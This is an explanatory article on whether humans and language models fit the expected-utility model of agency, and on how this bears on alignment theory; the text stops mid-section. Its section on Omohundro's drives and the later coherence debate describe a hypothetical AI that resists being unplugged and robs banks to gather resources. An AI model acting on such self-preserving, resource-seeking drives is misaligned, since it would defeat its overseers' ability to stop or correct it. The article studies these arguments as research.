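# How well humans and current AI models are described as agents, and why it matters for alignment theory

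## What it means to describe a system as an agent

AI alignment is the effort to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. In alignment theory, an agent is a system whose behaviour one can predict well by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and chooses actions that serve those goals. The textbook example is a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit. Alignment theory treats both AI systems and the people whose wishes they should serve as agents. It often uses a stricter definition, in which an agent has a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers, and takes the action that scores highest on average. How well this stricter definition fits people and the language models of 2025 and 2026 is an empirical question.

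The answers matter most to two lines of research, agent foundations and value learning. Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what agents are and how idealised agents reason, with the aim of helping alignment. Hallgren (2026) observes in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* that researchers in this field typically have in mind utility maximisers that revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Value learning means inferring what people want from what they do or say, so that an AI system can act on it. Much of this work assumes that people are also utility maximisers of this kind.

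One choice is not enough to tell why a person or an AI system made it. Suppose an airline offers a stranded passenger either €400 now or a 50% chance of €1,000, and she takes the €400. A language model, a neural network that produces text, is asked in writing to choose between the same options and also answers "€400". The passenger may dislike risk, need cash tonight, or have ticked the first box on the form. The model may have something like a preference for sure gains, may be continuing the text as such text usually continues, or may favour whichever option is listed first.

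### Preferences, utility and the theorem

To prefer one option to another, in the technical sense, is to be disposed to take it when both are on offer. As long as every option has a certain outcome, a utility function only has to get the order right: 3, 2, 1 and 90, 5, 1 express the same ranking of three meals. The gaps between the numbers start to matter when options are gambles. Decision theorists call a gamble a lottery, meaning a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The expected utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes:

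$$EU(L) = p_1 u(x_1) + p_2 u(x_2) + \dots + p_n u(x_n)$$

An expected utility maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility. If €0 has a utility of 0, €400 a utility of 0.65 and €1,000 a utility of 1, the claim has an expected utility of 0.5. The maximiser therefore accepts the €400, even though the claim is worth €500 on average.

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a chooser behaves like such a maximiser if her preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

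- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Incomplete preferences break this axiom, because they leave some pairs unranked without treating them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. No outcome is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering.
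- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does when the same chance of the same third thing dilutes both. Someone who prefers a sure €400 to an even chance of €1,000 must also prefer a 50% chance of €400 to a 25% chance of €1,000.

If her preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, and her preferences determine the rest. An observer could find the utility of €400 by varying the odds of the claim until she is indifferent between the claim and the €400. If that happens at 65%, the utility is 0.65. With ten outcomes, ten such numbers determine her choice between any two of the infinitely many possible lotteries.

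Whether anyone ought to obey the axioms is a separate question. The usual arguments for obeying them use money pumps, which are series of trades that leave a violator poorer and with nothing in return. The theorem also doesn't specify how an agent arrives at her choices, so she need not calculate anything.

### Allowing for noise

Real choosers do not repeat themselves perfectly. The passenger might take the claim on another day. A language model normally picks each successive piece of text by a weighted random draw, so the same question can bring different answers. Read strictly, the theorem leaves no room for such reversals except where the chooser is indifferent. Empirical work therefore often uses a random utility model, a statistical model in which choices follow a utility function plus noise. At every choice each option gets its utility plus a fresh random error, and the option with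 the higher total wins. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of choosing A over B takes the logit form:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))/s}}$$

Here *s* sets the amount of noise. With utilities of 0.65 and 0.5 and *s* at 0.1, the passenger takes the €400 about 82 times in 100. Her choices approach perfect consistency as *s* shrinks and a coin toss as it grows.

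The model still rules out some patterns of choice. Odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 4.5 to 1 and B beats C at 2.7 to 1, A must beat C at about 12 to 1. A chooser who picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each nine times in ten, fits no utility function at any level of noise. However, choice frequencies alone determine only the ratio of the utility gap to the noise, so strong preferences with a lot of noise can look the same as weak preferences with little noise.

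Developers also use the logit formula when training language models. They first adjust a network's billions of internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word, across a vast body of text. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers fit a reward model, a second network that scores answers, to those comparisons, commonly using the logit formula with the score in place of *u*. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. They also apply reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable results, such as writing code that must pass tests.

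*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, among several methods that assume a reward or utility function models human preferences well. A model trained this way is not necessarily a utility maximiser itself. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) describe most current AI systems as essentially token-prediction machines, though with some emergent ability to generalise to new applications.

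### How the claim can be empty

"It maximises a utility function" has no content until someone specifies what the utilities attach to. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a construction that turns any behaviour whatever into utility maximisation. Write down a system's complete policy, that is, the action it takes after every possible history of the world so far. Then define

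$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system collects a utility of 1 at every step, and any other policy collects less. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action that starts with the letter "A". Both are perfect expected utility maximisers, yet neither seems to be pursuing a goal. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in a comment on Shah's post, extends the point to every object in the universe. Even a bottle cap maximises utility if the utility function assigns 1 to the consequences its behaviour actually has and 0 to all others.

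The construction works because the outcomes are whole histories. Someone who swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for an apple, paying a little each time, appears to have intransitive preferences if the outcomes are pieces of fruit. If the outcomes are complete histories, none repeats, and she may simply rank highest the history in which she makes those swaps. Shah adds that in a deterministic world, where no lotteries arise, the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking. The axioms do rule out some behaviour if utilities are assigned only to snapshots of the world at a single time, but a function over snapshots cannot express everything people care about, such as how a result came about. AI Impacts concludes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, meaning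 that the system's choices fit one stable utility function.

Fernandez accepts all this but argues that a function that rewards whatever happens cannot be used to predict what will happen. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot just as well as a long one that models the world and ranks its possible futures. His own definition is not trivially true of everything: a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximiser, or something close to one.

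### Three tests that give the claim content

One way to judge whether a system should be described as an agent is to compare how well that description and a rival one predict its behavior. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished the physical stance, predicting a thing from its physical make-up, from the intentional stance, predicting it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Newton's laws predict a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground does, since the wish wouldn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

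Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" as a table that maps what is in front of the system, together with its last move, to its next move. They describe an "agent" as a goal plus a tendency to take the best step towards it, with some probability of a step that is not the best. Each description assigns a probability to the observed moves. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

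$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{P(\text{moves} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{moves} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{moves} \mid \text{device})}$$

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons as possible goals. The scores below are negative logarithms of the probability that each description assigned to the moves, so lower is better.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
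|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

A system can be inefficient and still count as an agent, which matters for assessing humans fairly. Whether it counts also depends on which kinds of agent the observer allows. The agent description of the path that changes direction scores 30.3 when the model lets goals switch, but with one fixed goal it scores 92.1, which is worse than the device description. The better of the two descriptions can also still be a poor one. On the random path, a fair four-sided die would have scored 138.6, better than either.

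**Transfer to new choices.** Shah replied to Fernandez that the best available model may reflect the observer's ignorance. Some of his relatives treat their laptops as though the machines had goals, which may be the best model for a person with no technical knowledge but reveals little about laptops. On the stronger reading, a system is well described as an agent if predictions from a goal turn out accurate and precise in situations the observer has not yet seen. Researchers can make such predictions from the passenger's utilities. If €400 is worth 0.65 to her, she should take a 70% chance of €1,000 over it and refuse a 60% chance, and researchers can fix the number first and then check those choices. They cannot predict new choices from Shah's all-purpose function, because nobody can fill in its values until the behaviour has occurred.

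A claim that a system is an agent has to specify the range of new situations it covers. Hallgren treats describing a system as an agent as a modelling choice, judged by how well it predicts the system's behaviour in a given context. His main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. Feedback equations predict its behaviour well under familiar disturbances, but a description in terms of goals does better when the challenge is new.

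**Response to changed consequences.** In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues' approach, which compresses past behaviour, considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe looks optimal for stopping water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its way of choosing if its actions affected the world differently.

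The smallest example from Kenton and colleagues is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It steps left or right, but ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Aiming right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and aiming left gets it with probability 0.30. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, and the mouse starts aiming left after learning of the change over repeated trials, then the location of the cheese was a reason for its choice. They show that, under suitable assumptions, experiments of this kind identify which variables in a system are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. To tell a goal from a means, they cut the variable off from everything it affects and check whether the decision still responds.

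A thermostat fails the test because it would carry on as before if its heater were rewired to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes. Language models are harder to classify because, although their weights are also fixed after training, they can be told in plain words that the consequences have changed, just as a person can. If the airline's form swaps the two boxes and the model still answers with the first, position was driving its choice. If it picks the box that now has the €400, it has passed a small version of the test. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) has since adopted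 the definition for AI systems under the name "functional agency", which does not imply that the system has experiences.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who call a system a utility maximiser may mean that its choices fit a utility function, that something inside it computes one, or that the choices of systems like it will fit one more closely as those systems become more capable.

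Saying that a system fits the description of an agent is a claim about its behaviour, and the tests above are direct evidence about it. The claim implies little about the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. The network is entirely reactive, yet it plays at a high level even without searching through future moves, and "it wants to win" is a far simpler description of it than a list of its weights.

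Calling a system an agent can be a claim about what its brain or network computes, and testing that claim requires looking inside. Chai and Railton come closer to this sense of agency when they break it into capacities that a system may have to different degrees, including representing its surroundings, assigning expected values to its possible behaviours, and selecting behaviour on that basis. A system could compute such values and still choose erratically if noise or some other process intervenes before it acts. The claim about internal computation matters for safety because, as Shah argues, an explicitly represented utility function would have to be relatively simple, and simple utility functions are the most likely to produce goal-directed behaviour.

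The claim about capability concerns a trend, so settling it requires comparing weaker and stronger systems on the same test. Knowing how well today's systems fit the description of an agent is not enough to show whether the fit improves with capability.

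## The view that capable minds approach a single utility function

Many alignment researchers have expected AI systems to fit a utility function more closely as they become more capable. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as explicit utility functions and will try to act as rational economic agents. He called these "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. His prediction covers how systems behave, how they compute internally, and how both change as systems become more capable.

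The prediction matters because a capable maximiser might do harm. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. It also has a reason to rob banks, because money would buy it chess tutors and computing power. Its utility function doesn't penalise either action. The argument for expecting AI systems to become such maximisers starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause.

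### How inconsistent preferences cost money

Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and that she will pay $1 for any move to a city she prefers. The cities come from Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

1. She starts in Memphis. She prefers Chicago, so she pays $1 and goes there.
2. From Chicago she prefers New York, so she pays another $1.
3. From New York she prefers Memphis, so she pays a third dollar.

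She is back where she started, $3 poorer, and ready to go round again. No utility function fits her choices, because it would have to assign Memphis a higher number than New York, New York a higher number than Chicago, and Chicago a higher number than Memphis. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls a plan like hers a dominated strategy, because she could have stayed put and been strictly better off.

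The pump depends on several assumptions. She must care about money, her preferences must stay the same, and Memphis at the end must be worth as much to her as Memphis at the start. She must also decide on each offer without looking ahead, since a traveller who foresaw all three might refuse the first. Yudkowsky addresses the money assumption by letting the payment stand for time, or anything else she could have used to get something she wants.

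Circular preferences are the easy case. To show why probabilities have to enter choices in a consistent way, Yudkowsky adapts a puzzle known as the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, someone with both preferences needs a utility function with

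$$u(1\text{m}) > 0.9\,u(5\text{m}) \quad \text{and} \quad 0.5\,u(1\text{m}) < 0.45\,u(5\text{m}).$$

Doubling both sides of the second inequality gives the opposite of the first, so no such function exists. The preferences violate the independence axiom, since the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a 50% chance of nothing mixed in.

A money pump exists here too. A switch has two settings, A for the $1 million and B for the 90% chance of $5 million, and it starts at A. A coin toss decides whether the player gets nothing or whatever the switch is set to. Before the toss she faces the smaller probabilities, so she pays a cent to move the switch to B. If she wins the toss, she faces a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another cent to move the switch back. Leaving the switch at A would have saved her one cent if she lost the toss and two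 if she won.

She might reply that she values the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky grants that a feeling about the probabilities themselves does not fit the expected utility formalism. He answers that she is giving up a chance at another $4 million for a minute of comfort, which is a poor trade unless the comfort is what she cares about most.

The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator in the essay who cares only about saving as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one person and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more people by moving the money. Once he can't save more lives this way, his spending looks as if he had set a single price on a life, for instance by accepting everything below $500,000 per life and rejecting everything above, though options too large for the remaining budget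 complicate this a little. Yudkowsky stresses that the administrator need not have any such figure in mind.

He also concedes that his examples are intuitive demonstrations and that the real theorems are harder. He considers Abraham Wald's complete class theorem the central one. Roughly, it shows that any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some starting probabilities or performs worse than a rule that matches it. His case rests on the number of such results. Expected utility, he writes, "is the only structure that has this great big family of discovered theorems", so he takes it as the best interim guess about how a sufficiently advanced AI would look to people.

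Omohundro goes further and expects the utility function to be written down inside the system. A system that can rewrite its own code will foresee that its later versions will do the same. If its goals are only implicit in a complicated algorithm, a careless change could turn an agent that loves books into one that burns them. The system therefore has a reason to state its goals explicitly and protect them. This argument applies only to systems that already have goals, can model the effects of changing themselves, and can make the changes.

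### From wasted resources to pressure towards coherence

Inconsistency can cause losses, but it will disappear only if something detects the loss and changes the system. Omohundro argues that competition can do this. Trading partners can profit from a firm's inconsistent choices, and rival species can profit from an animal's, so markets and natural selection both tend to remove them. However, competition only penalises weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting. An AI system that examines its own design could look for every possible weakness and fix those that don't take too many resources. In his 2013 article, Omohundro concludes that self-improving systems will become more and more rational as they gain resources.

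*Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, the explanatory website for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, sets out this step in more detail. In its example, a traveller spends $150 on three taxi rides and ends up where she began. If the traveller is an AI system, it might notice the waste and modify itself, or its programmers might notice and correct it. Reinforcement learning would favour variants of the system that kept the $150. Each of these processes requires only that particular losses be treated as losses, not that anyone know the theorems or object to irrationality as such.

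Arbital predicts that people will be unable to foresee any large inconsistency in an advanced system's behaviour, because if people can work out where the system will go wrong, the system can too, and can correct it. The system could still be inconsistent in many ways that are too subtle for people to find. Arbital does not predict perfect coherence, because no system with limited computing power could achieve it. For example, even an advanced system might give a difficult theorem a lower probability than it later gives the theorem together with a helpful lemma, because thinking of the lemma made a proof easier to see. This is inconsistent, since a conjunction can never be more probable than one of its parts.

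The article also identifies ways the prediction could fail:

- The process that makes a system capable might overlook some type of inconsistency, and the system itself might tolerate it.
- Some inconsistencies might cost the system nothing, in which case there is no reason to spend effort on removing them.
- Developers might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on an enormous amount of computing power while preventing it from improving itself.
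- There might be a better way to make decisions than expected utility that nobody has discovered.

Because of these exceptions, a predictable inconsistency in a current system is strong evidence against the prediction only if the system has been under heavy pressure to perform well and the inconsistency hurts its performance. For example, ranking imaginary holidays inconsistently may never have hurt a language model's performance.

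### Shah's objection and Grace's reply

Written out in full, the argument from money pumps to dangerous AI has four steps:

1. A system whose choices fit no utility function sometimes ends up worse off by its own standards than it needed to.
2. Training, competition and self-correction remove such losses as systems become more capable.
3. The choices of very capable systems will therefore fit a utility function, at least as far as people can tell.
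4. A system whose choices fit a utility function pursues goals in the world, so it will tend to gather resources and resist being switched off.

*There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay, disputes the first step. It says that money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions that could be false, and it mainly criticizes the money pump for completeness.

Shah disputes the fourth step. He accepts that anyone who departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, and his objection would hold even if every advanced system were perfectly coherent. The twitching robot in his example is a perfect maximiser, yet it gathers no resources and would not resist being switched off. We therefore cannot conclude from coherence alone that an AI system will be dangerous.

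In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts reconstructs the objection as an argument that any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, so learning that a system is a maximiser doesn't help an observer predict its behaviour. She accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion, for two reasons.

One reason is that coherence may leave every behaviour possible and still make some far more likely than others. A robot built to want one exact sequence of twitches is conceivable, but few training processes would produce it.

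Her other reason is that an observer can make behaviour look coherent when the system producing it is not. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 version that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for what $5 used to buy. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it actually has separate preferences for gym access, better access and saving money, and weighs them differently each time, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

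Grace's argument depends on preferences being more than patterns in behaviour. She compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit and talk. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once its couple agrees. Grace argues that the parts of a single system can likewise conflict without its behaviour showing it. A theorem about choices cannot establish whether a given AI system has such parts, because that depends on the system's internal workings.

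She then argues that resolving these conflicts usually makes a system more goal-directed. If an agent values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It will want roughly what it wanted before and waste less in getting it. A company that replaces its chief executive every few months wastes effort much as an agent with unresolved conflicts does, because each new executive reverses the previous one's plans.

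Grace presents these claims about direction as plausible hypotheses and does not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. The strength of the pressure is unknown. Humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, though she notes that well-designed machines have achieved some things much faster than evolution did. She also leaves open whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become coherent. AI Impacts adds that coherence arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices could frustrate, so some possible systems would not be under this pressure.

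Shah and Grace therefore disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. In her reply, Grace accepts Shah's logical point that a coherent system need not be goal-directed. Her own claim is about which systems are likely to exist, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has no bearing on that.

### What a system has to care about

To get from coherence to the chess robot, one must also assume that the system mainly cares about how the world turns out later, and that it could reach the result it wants in more than one way. Three delivery robots show why this assumption matters. The first cares only whether the parcel arrives by noon. The second cares only that each turn it makes matches a printed sheet. The third wants the parcel to arrive by noon but also wants never to cross a private garden.

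A utility function can describe each of the three robots perfectly. Driving in circles lowers the first robot's utility, and so does being switched off at eleven. If the printed sheet describes a circle, the second robot loses no utility by following it forever or by being switched off. The third has a reason to be efficient and to keep running, but it will not take the shortcut through the garden. Someone who looked only at where parcels ended up might call that wasteful, but it isn't by the robot's own standards.

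Training could supply the missing premise. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results rewards a system for what it achieves. A policy that values running in circles for its own sake will score badly unless doing so helps with the task. Commercial demand also favors systems that achieve results, since most customers want parcels delivered and programs that work. This is a better argument for expecting goal-directed AI than the theorems provide, and it does not depend on them.

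It also supports a narrower conclusion, because training penalises waste only where the waste lowers the score, and rewards a concern for outcomes only in the situations it covers. People who rate a model's answers may also reward how the model behaves, such as being honest or refusing to help with a crime. If such training instils preferences at all, they could be partly about outcomes and partly about the system's own behaviour. A system with both kinds of preference could be highly coherent and still turn down the most effective way of reaching its goals.

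### Selection theorems

If the argument depends mostly on the pressures on a system, one could study those pressures directly, as the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed in his 2021 post *Selection Theorems*. A selection theorem is a result about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, a market or the training of a neural network. The theorem might concern whether the favoured agents have a utility function, a model of the world, or several parts with different preferences. Coherence arguments are candidate selection theorems, but they usually leave the selection process vague.

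A result on betting that John Kelly published in 1956 shows what a more definite version looks like. Suppose several investors bet repeatedly, at even money, on the same coin, which lands heads 60% of the time. An investor who stakes a fraction *f* of her wealth on heads each time has a long-run growth rate per toss of

$$g(f) = 0.6 \ln(1 + f) + 0.4 \ln(1 - f)$$

The rate is highest at *f* = 0.2, where her wealth grows by about 2% per toss. An investor who stakes half her wealth has a higher expected gain on each toss, 10% against 4%, but a few very lucky runs account for that average. In the long run, she almost certainly loses about 3% per toss. After enough tosses, the investor who stakes a fifth will almost certainly own nearly all the money. That investor behaves as if she were maximising the expected logarithm of her wealth, whether or not she intends to.

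The market thus selects a particular utility function, which a money pump cannot do. But it selects that function only because wealth compounds, the same bet recurs, and success means owning a larger share of the money. The result would no longer hold if each investor could bet only once, or if a regulator topped up everyone's account after each toss. A similar theorem about AI systems would have to describe in comparable detail what their training rewards.

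### General agents and world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves a result of this kind about knowledge. Under three main assumptions, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, meaning a set of predictions about what each action will lead to.

- **The environment.** It has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other.
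- **The goals.** Someone gives the agent a goal, which may be a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as reaching one state and then another. Goals can also offer alternatives, so that achieving either of two sequences counts as success.
- **The agent's competence.** For every such goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any policy could achieve. With δ at 0.1, it always does at least 90% as well as possible.

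The conclusion is that the agent's policy determines an approximate model of the environment. Let *P* be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. An observer who sees only how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate that satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent bets on its own actions. Suppose the mouse on the ice, whose step to the right succeeds 75% of the time, can return to the middle square after each attempt. It must choose between two goals: landing on the right more than *r* times in 100 attempts, or landing there at most *r* times. Its first move has to signal which goal it chose. A competent mouse will choose "more than" when *r* is 50 and "at most" when *r* is 90. The value of *r* at which it switches, somewhere near 75, shows its estimate of the step's chance of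 success.

Imperfect mice may switch a little too early or too late, but longer sequences reduce the resulting error. With *P* at 0.75 and δ at 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.065 when *n* is 101 and about 0.02 when *n* is 1,001. When *n* is 1, there is no bound. An agent that only faces one-step goals has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work.

Richens and colleagues show how to recover an agent's world model from its behaviour and its goals. Their theorem takes the goals as given, so it does not recover a utility function. It also assumes that the agent pursues each goal almost as well as possible. A planner instead uses a world model and a goal to work out what to do, and someone trying to infer a person's goals uses her behaviour and a model of her circumstances.

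An agent could satisfy the theorem without preferring any goal to any other. Suppose a robot does whatever its operator types. The operator sends it from Memphis to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and it plans each journey perfectly. The operator may be wasting money, but the robot has done everything the theorem requires.

The theorem also has limited implications for what is inside a network. Richens and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable and general agent must encode a world model in its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, because its policy is a function of them. They see this as theoretical support for efforts to recover such models from networks. But their method reconstructs the model from the agent's responses to many goals, so the information could be spread across the whole policy, without any single component that the network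 uses before acting.

A 2026 extension, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops two of the restrictions, so the result also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings and agents that choose partly at random. This brings it closer to language models, which usually see only their input and normally choose words partly at random. The paper does not show that any current model is competent enough, over a wide enough range of goals, for the theorem to apply.

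*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the original result as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and observes that most research on language-model agents has focused on how they choose actions. Its developers train a language model to predict what an agent's environment will do next, then use the model either as a separate simulator or as part of the agent.

With better prediction of this kind, Omohundro's chess robot would know that it can't win any more games once it is unplugged. It would still have no reason to resist being unplugged unless it also wanted to keep winning.

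## The view that a mind is a coalition

Omohundro's chess robot has one goal, and everything it does serves that goal. People do not always behave that way. A person might set an alarm for six to go running, then switch it off and go back to sleep. One explanation is that a mind consists of several interests that compete, bargain or block one another. Several researchers have built theories on this idea, and some expect it to hold for AI systems too.

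### Bargaining between successive selves

A reward usually seems less valuable the longer one has to wait for it. The standard model in economics, exponential discounting, reduces its value by a constant proportion for each day of delay. If a day's wait cuts the value by 40%, then a reward of 15 tomorrow is worth 9 today, and a reward of 10 today is better. The 10 also looks better ten days in advance, because the extra wait shrinks both rewards by the same factor, so someone who discounts this way is impatient but sticks to her plans.

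The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues against this model in *Précis of Breakdown of Will* (2005). Conventional theories, he writes, suppose that a governing faculty such as the ego evaluates future choices consistently over time. His alternative is hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by its delay. In the simplest version, a reward of size *A* that arrives after *D* days has the present value

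$$V = \frac{A}{1 + D}$$

On the day the 10 is due, she prefers it to 15 tomorrow, because the 15 is worth only 7.5 to her then. Ten days ahead she prefers the 15, which she values at 1.25, compared with 0.91 for the 10. The day before the 10 is due, she values both at 5. So she plans to wait for the 15 until almost the last moment, and then takes the 10. A trader could make money from her, because she would pay a little ten days ahead to exchange the 10 for the 15, and pay again on the day to reverse the exchange. She can rank all her options on any one day, so a utility function fits that day's choices, but no single function fits her choices across all the days.

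Ainslie treats a person's successive selves as parties to a bargain. Today's self cannot bind tomorrow's, but she can take today's choice as a sign of what she will do next time. Suppose the same choice comes up every three days, and she believes that whatever she does now, she will also do on the next nine occasions. She is then comparing two series of ten rewards. The smaller rewards have a total present value of 18.06 and the larger ones 18.19, so she waits. With nine rewards in each series, the totals would be 17.70 and 17.67, and she would take the smaller reward. The bargain works because a hyperbolic discount curve falls slowly at long delays, so the larger reward is worth slightly more in each of the later comparisons, and these differences add up. Comparing whole series would not help the exponential discounter, who prefers the smaller reward every time.

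In *"Eyes Open" Self Control* (2012), Ainslie calls such arrangements self-enforcing contracts. They require neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. They also make people harder to predict, because the incentives no longer determine a unique preference. If she expects to give in next time whatever she does today, waiting gains her only today's 15, so she takes the 10. If she thinks giving in would set a precedent, she waits. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. To predict her choice, an observer who knew how much she valued each reward and how steeply she discounted would still need to know whether she regarded today as an exception.

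### Shard theory

Ainslie's selves want the same rewards and disagree only about when. In shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022, the competing interests want different things. Pope and Turner hold that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that particular contexts activate and that earlier rewards have formed. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, illustrates how a shard might form:

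1. Someone tells a joke, her friend smiles, and the smile activates her brain's reward system.
2. Her brain assigns credit, which means that it strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to see her friend or to tell a joke.
3. Those thoughts then come more readily in similar situations.

After enough repetitions she has something like a friendship shard, which influences her decisions in contexts that activate it. The LessWrong forum's page on *Shard Theory* adds that shards in a large network could be sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another, which might explain why people act against their better judgement and why their values change when they reflect on them. Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* presents the theory as an account of reinforcement learners in general, so its predictions apply to AI models as well as people.

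Shard theory's predictions differ from those of expected utility maximisation when a cue changes but the consequences do not. A photograph of a friend on someone's desk gives her no new information about him, so it should not affect whether she phones him if she maximises expected utility. If she has a friendship shard that needs a cue, the photograph makes the call more likely. Shard theory also ties values to a learner's history, whereas a utility function describes only what someone values. Two people with identical reward systems would come to care about different things if different actions had earned them rewards.

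A utility function can still describe this behaviour if it treats a call with the photograph in view and a call without it as different outcomes, but that is a step towards Shah's function, which fits any behaviour. Shard theory can also be made to fit any behaviour, because an observer can explain a surprising choice by adding another shard. It makes a definite prediction only if someone specifies, before the choice, which cues activate which shards.

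The theory may also tie values too closely to the situations in which people learned them. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with psychological and neuroscientific accounts of learning. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a signal that accompanies a reward. However, the theory does not address top-down influences in the brain, which may make learned values depend less on context. For example, someone who concludes on reflection that honesty matters may then be honest in situations where she has never been rewarded for it.

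### Committees whose members can veto

Shard theory is a claim about what happens inside a brain or network. John Wentworth, who proposed the search for selection theorems, reached a similar view from the mathematics of choice. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he models a mind as a group of subagents, each with its own preferences and a say in what the whole mind does.

His example is someone who prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. She won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. Nobody can lead her through a circle of trades like the traveller who paid to return to Memphis, because she refuses the first swap. Yet no utility function fits her. If the function gave the two toppings different numbers, she would always swap the lower one for the higher. If it gave them the same number, she would accept a free swap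 in either direction.

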